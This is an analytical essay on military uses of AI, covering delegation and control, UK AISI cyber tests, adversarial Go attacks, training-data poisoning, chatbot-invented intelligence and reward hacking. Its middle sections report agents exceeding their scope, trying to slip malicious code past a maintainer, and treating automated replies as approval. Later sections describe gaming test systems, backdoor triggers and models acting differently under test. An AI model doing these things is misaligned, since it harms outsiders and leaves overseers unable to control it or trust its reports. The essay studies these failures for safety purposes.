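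Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. A program that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to compute will learn more than one that answers using only the data people give it. An agent can always imitate a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

That last step assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, which a worried government would doubt. Also, the actions that make a program more intelligent are mostly harmless. Choosing which satellite photograph to look at next is an action in Gwern's sense, but a state can allow it without letting the program fire weapons. The argument from speed is harder to answer. Gwern describes signs that the pressure of work was leading the human overseers of American drones to approve decisions without really reviewing them.

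Gwern predicts that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but accepts that fear of rare disasters, or of one fault spreading through a whole drone fleet, may slow or stop adoption. An agent that might attack the wrong country would be considerably worse, no matter how fast it was.

CNAS argues that the more capable an AI system becomes, the more its owners could gain by lifting the limits on its access and authority, if they were confident it was aligned. It says the most valuable abilities, which it lists as long autonomous operation, advanced cyber operations, AI research and strategic planning, also create the greatest alignment problems. A model with strong cyber skills might copy itself to outside computers, where its operators would lose most of their ability to stop it. A model that helped to train its successor could pass on its own flaws. CNAS concludes that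 the decisive edge will go to whoever can deploy systems they can rely on.

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release after internal tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately what it had done. A government losing a war might have used the model anyway, since it would be less able to wait for the next version than a company with a reputation to protect.

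### Delegating in steps

A state can give an AI more authority than an adviser has without letting it run the war. A navy could let agents search for submarines, and later let them trail the ones they found, while keeping the decision to attack for itself. The agents' permission could expire after two days or apply only within a set area. Some limits work whatever the agent's aims are. For example, a drone without a warhead cannot sink a submarine.

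Armed forces already delegate in this way. The Phalanx gun on many warships can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, because a missile may arrive within seconds, but the gun defends only the area close to the ship. Trading firms run some of the fastest autonomous software in the world and cap how much it can buy or sell. They need these caps because faulty software can lose money very quickly. In 2012 it cost Knight Capital, one of Gwern's examples, more than $400 million in under an hour.

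So competition can lead a state to rely heavily on autonomous agents without relying on them entirely. The difficulty for decisive advantage comes in the last hour of a disarming strike, when agents would have to choose among moving targets with little or no contact, and nobody could review their choices in time.

Still, that mission is short and its aim fairly narrow. The government would need agents that obeyed it for an hour, in a task its planners had studied for months. That requirement is severe, but it falls well short of full alignment.

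### Soldiers, allies and mercenaries

States have long fought through people who share their aims only in part. Most conscripts would rather not serve. Britain relied on the Soviet Union to do most of the land fighting against Nazi Germany, although Churchill and Stalin wanted very different things for Europe. The Wagner mercenary group captured Bakhmut for Russia in May 2023, then marched towards Moscow the following month.

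*Armed Servants* (2003), by the Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver, treats civilian leaders as employers and the armed forces as their employees. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. Civilians decide how closely to monitor officers, and officers consider how likely they are to be caught and punished. Shared preferences make shirking less likely, but monitoring and punishment can partly make up for a lack of them. If AI agents were like officers, reliable control might therefore be enough without full alignment.

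But control can make a military less effective. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, centralise decisions and discourage units from communicating with each other. These measures protect the ruler but make the army worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein's forces performed poorly for much of the Iran–Iraq War. From 1986 he relaxed such measures in part of his army, and it won a series of battles in 1988.

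A government that distrusted its agents would be tempted to take similar measures, such as giving each agent only part of the information, stopping the agents from communicating and requiring approval for every step. These measures would remove most of the benefit of delegating. Saddam's experience is somewhat encouraging, though, because he loosened his control when he needed to win and still stayed in power for another fifteen years.

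The comparison with human mutiny is imperfect. A mutiny has to spread from one person to another, and most of the Russian army did not join Wagner's, but copies of one model could all act on the same flaw without conspiring. CNAS says a single dominant model could be a single point of failure, and suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers.

Human soldiers can also refuse individually. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. If copies of one model received the same order in the same circumstances, probably nearly all would refuse or nearly all would obey. A ruler might welcome such uniform obedience, but it would become a threat to the ruler if somebody else gained the ability to give the orders.

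People may also struggle to judge the agents' work. Politicians often know less about war than their generals, but they can ask other generals. If an agent is better at strategy than any person, the only competent second opinion may come from another AI. Punishment may not work either, because it is unclear what would be the equivalent of a prison sentence or a lost pension. Experience of managing generals also offers little guidance on how to keep control of a superintelligence.

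In other ways, AI agents should be easier to manage than officers. A government can put the same model through a thousand rehearsals, read its written reasoning and retrain it, which a general would not accept. How much this helps depends on whether the model behaves in the field as it did in rehearsal.

### What the UK's tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has evidence on how well agents carry out long tasks and how often they exceed their authority. This evidence comes mostly from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into.

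One cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives an unconfirmed figure of 6 in 10 for Mythos in May 2026. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, 2 in 10 would mean about 95 per cent success on each step and 6 in 10 about 98 per cent, so a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to the result of a long mission.

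AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a state could run copies against a thousand similar networks for roughly $168,000.

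Military networks would probably be much harder to break into than the test range, which had automated protection but no human defenders. A configuration error also let the models start further inside than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the results suggest that capability is becoming less of an obstacle, as CNAS expected.

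The agents were less dependable about staying within their limits. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive the person who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. One agent also left messages and instructions that agents in other runs found and used. (The same month, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.)

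The models behaved very differently across the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to succeed within them.

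The incident also shows how a careful organisation can delegate more than it meant to. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same permission let a more capable model do much more. A state that wants to stop at a particular step has to reconsider that step with every new model. It also has to watch closely, since AISI did not notice the unsanctioned actions that began on 25 July until the 28th.

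Even if the agents thought everything was simulated, that would not fully explain their attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Adding statements that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

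Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but at widely varying rates. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted models from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. AISI (2026) treats this behaviour as a failure of alignment, which it defines as a model reliably acting as intended and respecting its limits. This standard is weaker than full alignment and closer to obedience, but Mythos 5 still did not meet it.

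AISI tested GPT-6 Astra separately, entirely in simulation and with its cyber safeguards off. Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, though Eastern Eye notes that it had a smaller set of tests. Astra still occasionally completed them after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI warns that the model might have behaved differently if it suspected a simulation.

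OpenAI's tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol exceeded its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Both results could be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A military buyer therefore cannot treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of the model.

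### What such rates would mean for a commander

Suppose a commander sent agents on ten missions, and each had the same independent chance of a scope violation as in AISI's tests.

| Test and model | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Chance of at least one in ten missions |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 90% |
| Live internet, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | 25% |
| Simulation, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 97% |
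| Simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |

Real violation rates could be much lower, since AISI chose permissive conditions and an army could set stricter ones. They could also be higher in the confusion of war. Copies of one model would not fail independently, so the commander might see no violations for months, then dozens in one day when something new triggered them.

In a conventional war, a commander might accept some unintended harm. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States still won easily. If an agent sent to disable an enemy's railways also damaged an unrelated company, a government fighting for survival would probably keep using it.

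Secret preparations for a disarming strike leave much less room for error. Agents might have to stay undetected inside an enemy's networks for months, and one deceptive message to the wrong person could expose the whole operation. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer caught the malicious code. A violation could also start the war early. If an agent strayed into a rival's nuclear warning system, the rival might think a first strike had begun.

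To have a 95 per cent chance of no violations in 1,000 such missions, the commander would need a rate of about one in 20,000, again assuming independence. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the simulation was about one in 16.

Better instructions would help, but they have to leave room for judgement or there is little point in delegating. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, much as a good officer would tell subordinates under mission command. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

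The alternative is to use external restrictions that make violations impossible. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off, so the agents could not reach outsiders. A commander cannot disconnect an agent whose job is to break into an enemy's network. He can restrict it to a list of approved addresses, but the way into a well-hidden system may run through machines that the list's writers did not know about.

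## Brittleness and unpredictability in war

How an unreliable AI system fails largely determines whether it still makes its owner stronger. A rifle that jams weakens the soldier who carries it, while a bomb that hits the wrong house may kill the people inside and leave the attacker about as strong as before. Both kinds of failure are good reasons to worry about military AI, but only the first kind is evidence against the claim that AI brings military advantage.

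Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Can the owner find the fault before using the weapon? If so, engineers can fix it, or commanders can avoid the conditions that set it off.
- Does the fault strike each unit independently? Spares make up for independent faults, but not for one that every copy shares.
- Can the enemy provoke it? Fog lifts eventually, but an enemy will repeat whatever works.
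- Who bears the cost? It may fall on the owner's forces, on allies, on civilians, or on everyone if the failure starts a crisis between nuclear powers.

### What the Patriot's faults cost

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its software miscalculated time. The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the software cut it off after 24 digits and lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place and the battery never fired.

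According to a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, the Americans had learned from Israeli data two weeks before the attack that the error was already noticeable after eight hours of continuous operation. Army officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for much longer than that. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but when officials warned crews about "very long run times", they didn't say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud attack.

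In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The British inquiry found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a radar-homing missile because its criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. After the shootdown, the Army restricted the whole weapon. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews kept their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April a crew saw what turned out to be false signs of an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and destroyed an American F/A-18.

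A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot ran too automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human control and better ways of recognising friendly aircraft. It also credited the Patriot with confirmed intercepts of eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and a probable intercept of the ninth. Most generals would keep a weapon with that record, despite the danger to allied pilots.

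One of these faults was much easier to handle than the other. A crew that knows about the clock fault can restart the computer and lose a minute or so. But nobody could predict which aircraft the Patriot would next mistake for a missile, so the Army had to hold back every launcher, which also slowed the response to real missiles. Unpredictability can therefore harm a system's owner more than brittleness, because commanders can work around a limit they know about.

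People also fire on their own side without AI choosing the target. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group was the first person outside the ship to notice that a supposed cruise missile was marked as friendly. An AI that made this mistake less often than a tired crew would be an improvement.

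### Why an enemy makes brittleness worse

Suppose an image recogniser identifies vehicles correctly in 98 per cent of test photographs, and nearly all its mistakes involve one unusual pattern of camouflage net. The army will miss about 2 per cent of its targets if vehicles carry that net only by chance, but it could miss nearly all of them if the enemy discovers the weakness and puts the net on every vehicle. The test correctly measured the recogniser's accuracy, but only for conditions in which nobody is trying to fool it.

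This happens to weapons without modern AI too. The Excalibur is a GPS-guided American artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the shell hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was 6 per cent, because Russian forces had learned to jam it.

Peacetime testing can make the problem worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that developers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments fits the weapon more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics even though its training included them. An enemy who knew where the tests took place would have a good idea where to look for weaknesses.

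### The Go programs that lost to a bad player

This sort of weakness might disappear as AI becomes more capable, but the best evidence that this doesn't happen automatically comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Computers have played Go better than any human for years.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and researchers measure this search in "visits". KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo that they could query without limit. The attacking program won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

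The attacking program loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Beginners can learn to spot the trick in a few minutes, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

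KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 400 games against the updated program when it searched before moving. But when Wang and colleagues trained their attacker a little further, it started winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was training on many more of the hand-made positions, which later versions of KataGo had already done. For the second, they put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each.

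| Program under attack | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

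The defences partly worked. One attacker beat the nine-round program 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so letting the program search for longer sometimes helped a great deal. Defending against any one fixed attack was also easy. But attackers usually needed only a fraction of the computing power that had gone into the program they beat: 26 per cent for the 42 per cent result and less than 5 per cent for the 81 per cent one. Most of the new tricks were variations on the same ring. People hardly notice the differences, but a program that had learned to handle one shape often failed on the next.

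The original attacker even won 2.5 per cent of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, without any training against it. That rate is low, but the attacker is so weak that it should have won none. Two AI systems can therefore share a weakness even when their networks have different designs. This may weaken the case for CNAS's advice to buy from at least two developers, because both may use similar training methods. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, since a program that only plays opponents like itself is unlikely to explore strange positions. An army that rehearsed its AI mainly against copies of the same AI could have a similar problem.

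### How far a board game carries over to war

Robust AI should be relatively easy to build for Go, because the rules never change, each player has only a few hundred possible moves on each turn, and programs already play far better than people. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't achieve robustness there, it will probably be even harder in open-ended situations. War gives an enemy far more ways to interfere, including many that no designer has thought of.

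In other respects, exploiting an AI system's weaknesses is harder in war than in Go. The researchers could play millions of games against a frozen program, while an enemy would usually not have a copy of a secret military model. It would have to learn from captured drones, from similar commercial models, or from watching which of its vehicles survived. The owner could also retrain the model during the war, as American engineers did when Maven performed poorly at finding Russian tanks. The attacker would also have less freedom than a Go player, who can place a stone wherever the rules allow, because a tank battalion can't always arrange itself in a pattern that confuses a camera.

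A Go program also plays without human supervision. Someone who knew about the ring and was watching KataGo's games could have stepped in. Human supervision would help against weaknesses that people can easily spot, if they have time to look. It would help much less when the AI acts within seconds or makes judgements its supervisors can't follow.

The Go results show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could avoid, and that training against known tricks may not remove it. They don't show that an enemy could defeat every military AI. A buyer should find out how well a system scored and how long a determined team took to break it.

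### Tampering with the model beforehand

An enemy with access to a model during its training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. It might slip misleading examples into the training data, alter the finished parameters, or bribe an engineer to do either.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. This held for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The result is worrying for armed forces that use commercial models, because these are trained partly on public web pages, which anyone can write.

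Sabotaging a targeting system this way would be much harder, because ignoring one country's missile launchers is a far more complex behaviour than producing gibberish. The models were also small by current standards, and a developer might filter out the documents or train the behaviour away later. Later training may not work, however, since the behaviour planted in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived it. The attacker would also have to present the trigger to the model at the right moment, without having been able to rehearse.

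If the attack worked, though, it would be about the worst failure an owner could have, because the enemy would choose when it happened, it could affect every copy, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. CNAS advises governments to find out what happened during a model's training instead of relying only on tests of its output. It notes that many methods for detecting tampering also help to detect misalignment, so a military concerned only about sabotage still has reason to fund alignment research.

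### A Chinese ship and an invented cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military had begun to act on the claim. Two of their sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely and found that the claim came from a chatbot.

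Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which draws on the CNN investigation, explains how the error spread. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Readers elsewhere in the military received it with no obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

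The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. It's unclear which chatbot the analyst used or what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is possible but speculative, since boarding the ship might have led only to a diplomatic dispute.

American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when Washington accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. That dispute took weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection. In the 2026 case, aircraft were reportedly already in the air when officials discovered the error. AI can shorten the time available to catch false intelligence.

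Invented answers of this kind are common in some tests. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which advanced models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and to up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. But HalluLens dates from April 2025, so the models it tested are now old, and they had to answer from memory. An analyst's chatbot usually has documents to work from, which tends to reduce invention but not eliminate it.

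The rate also depends heavily on whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which the older o4-mini model answered 24 per cent of a set of hard questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly but only 26 per cent incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half. For intelligence work the newer model would be much safer, although a buyer who compared only the share of right answers would choose the older one.

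### Boats that stalled and targets that were wrong

The US Navy has had more ordinary problems with drone boats. In July 2025, during a test off California, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat rammed it, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. David Jeans of Reuters, who obtained videos of the collision, also reports that in a test a few weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain of the towing boat was thrown into the water but survived.

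A source told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software. Ukraine has had much more success with simpler boats, most of which people steer by remote control. They cost about $250,000 each, while an American autonomous boat can cost a few million dollars.

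These failures reduced the boats' value to their owner, but only for a time. No enemy was involved, and testing is supposed to find such faults before a war. The failures also show why unpredictability is a practical problem in a swarm, where each boat has to be predictable to the boats around it as well as to its commander, or one failure will cause another.

Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said the army approved the system for wide use after officers checked a sample of several hundred and found it about 90 per cent accurate. They said some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using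 AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

If the reported numbers are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants even by the army's own criteria. The army apparently found this error rate acceptable. Abraham's sources also said that officers could accept the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. The errors did Israel some harm by wasting bombs and losing it foreign support, but they didn't stop the system from producing targets.

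AI may also be blamed for failures that have other causes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career for two decades, so that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A military that uses AI to make up for this shortage will also lack people who could check its output.

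### Too much trust and too little

The checks in these cases depended on people, who tend to defer to a machine's output even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. All the students had the same instrument readings, but some also had an automated aid that failed to flag six events. Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of these events, while those with it noticed only 59 per cent.

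Language models may make this worse, because they write fluently and give precise details. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people can defer too much to a recommendation that comes with exact coordinates and a ranked list of targets. Outlook India relays officials' complaints that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools, that AI had increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly, and that there was no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output.

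Disuse is the opposite failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Soldiers in the field may bypass a tool they don't trust. In CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, John Babick describes the problem from the point of view of a destroyer's second-in-command, who needs sailors to trust the ship's AI enough to use it but not so much that they stop thinking. He also asks what happens if the crew come to rely on the AI and then lose it during a battle.

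Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and an analyst working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignores the tool stays at 80 per cent, and one who always defers to it gets 90. One who catches half of the tool's errors and rejects none of its right answers gets 95. On average, always deferring is better than ignoring the tool. But if the enemy finds a way to make the tool wrong half the time, the analyst who always defers drops to 50 per cent, while the one who ignores it stays at 80.

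An enemy can also attack trust in weapons. During the Vietnam War, American special forces secretly put exploding cartridges into North Vietnamese and Viet Cong ammunition supplies. They could rig only a tiny share of the cartridges, but they hoped to make enemy soldiers afraid of their own rifles. One spectacular failure by a military AI, especially if the enemy publicized its role in causing it, might similarly lead commanders to switch off thousands of systems that were working properly.

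### Which failures reduce military power

The table applies the four questions to the main kinds of failure. The answers are judgements rather than measurements.

| Failure | Can the owner find it before use? | Is it independent across units? | Can the enemy provoke it? | Who bears most of the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock error | Yes | Partly: only batteries left running too long | Not directly | The owner's soldiers |
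| Drone boats stalling | Usually | Partly: they share software | Perhaps, by jamming | The owner |
| A weakness like the one in Go | Only with a determined search | No | Yes, repeatedly | The owner |
| A planted trigger | Rarely | No | Yes, at a time of its choosing | The owner |
| Invented intelligence | Yes, if somebody checks the sources | Partly: many analysts may use one model | Perhaps, with false documents | Anyone in the resulting crisis |
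| Wrong names on a target list | Partly, by sampling | Partly: the same bias recurs | Perhaps, by imitating civilians | Civilians |

Hidden weaknesses that an enemy can exploit reduce an army's power the most, because they can disable its AI when the army most needs it. In a long war, the army can survive this if it keeps other weapons and retrains quickly, much as armies have recovered from jamming and new kinds of armour. A disarming strike would leave no time to retrain, so the same weakness could make the whole strike fail. An owner who wants decisive advantage therefore needs robustness against a clever enemy, which is much harder to achieve than reliability in tests. This does not necessarily mean that the owner needs full alignment. The Go program KataGo lost because it misjudged a ring of stones, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing any aim other than winning.

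Errors that mainly kill civilians reduce military power much less than errors that hit friendly forces. They are also less likely to disappear as AI improves, because the system's owner has less reason to fix them. A commander could use a more accurate system to spare civilians, or could accept the old error rate and strike more targets. Law, conscience and public pressure can affect that choice, but battlefield results alone may not give the commander a reason to spare civilians. Allies have more leverage than civilians because they can refuse to fly near a system that shoots at them.

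Crisis instability is harder to classify, because an error can end up harming the state that made it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side has no nuclear weapons, the stronger state may be able to absorb the consequences. Against a nuclear power, even an error that does the state no harm on the battlefield could lead to the destruction of one of its cities.

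## Reward hacking and wrong aims

The Go program KataGo lost because it played one kind of position badly. An AI can also fail by doing very well at something its owner never wanted, which is harder to notice because the results often look good. This can begin in training if the score rewards the wrong behaviour, or if it rewards the right behaviour but an AI with a different aim could also score well.

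### How a score comes to reward cheating

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever its scorer rates highly. The scorer may be a person, a set of automatic checks or another AI, but it can only rate the model based on the evidence it has.

The people who trained the robotic arm judged its grasps from one camera's view. A real grasp takes precise movements that usually fail at first, so the arm learned to block the view, which was easier. It didn't need any idea of deceiving people. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

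A rough calculation shows how quickly a trick can take over. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a problem succeed 20 per cent of the time, while a trick it uses in 1 per cent of attempts always earns full marks. If each round of training scales the use of each approach in proportion to its average mark, the ratio of trick attempts to honest ones grows fivefold per round. The trick then accounts for about 5 per cent of attempts after one round, 20 per cent after two, 56 per cent after three and 86 per cent after four.

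Real training is less tidy, but cheating still has the greatest advantage on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds. If a task is impossible, only cheating earns a reward. This is a problem for armed forces, which most want AI for the problems their own people find hardest.

Reward hacks have become more sophisticated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that was meant to win a boat race but circled endlessly, collecting the same targets for points. A recent OpenAI agent, assigned to recreate a software package, found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to reach the original program, and submitted a copy for a high reward.

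CNAS describes research in which models that had learned to reward hack also became more prone to sabotage and deception on other tasks. Standard safety training made them behave well only on questions similar to those in that training. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable helped. They still did it, but they no longer learned that breaking rules is rewarded. Developers could then forbid reward hacking in the instructions for actual use.

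### When the score is right and the aim is wrong

The game agent that ran to the right-hand edge earned its reward legitimately in training, by reaching the coin in every level. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward in training.

Reward hacking and wrong aims need different remedies. Giving the scorer better evidence fixed the robotic arm, but no scorer could have helped the game agent, because its scores were already correct. Its developers had to move the coin during training. That is easy once somebody has thought of it, but a battlefield has thousands of features that might always appear together in training and not in war.

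For example, an army might train an agent in exercises where every enemy radar guides anti-aircraft missiles. The agent would earn the same score whether it learned to destroy air defences or simply to destroy radars. In a real war, some of the radars might belong to the enemy's nuclear warning system. An agent that had learned the simpler goal of destroying radars would attack these efficiently, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. CNAS warns of this sort of danger from systems that learn to succeed tactically without regard for escalation.

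### Is misalignment really different from unreliability?

CNAS gives three reasons, each partly right, to treat misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability: more capability can make misalignment worse, testing may not reveal it, and the errors it causes are more likely to compound.

Several models support the claim about capability. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were large improvements on earlier models but were particularly prone to reward hacking. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. But CNAS also notes that some later OpenAI and Anthropic models were both more capable and better behaved. Capability therefore doesn't determine how often a model misbehaves, and it has more effect on how much harm each lapse can do.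 If a new model misbehaves half as often but each lapse does ten times the damage, the expected total damage is five times as high.

The claim about testing is weaker than it looks, because tests miss ordinary faults too. Nobody would have found the Patriot's clock error by testing a battery for an hour. Many wrong goals are also easy to find once a tester thinks of the right conditions, as with the moved coin. But some misaligned models, unlike a faulty clock, can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

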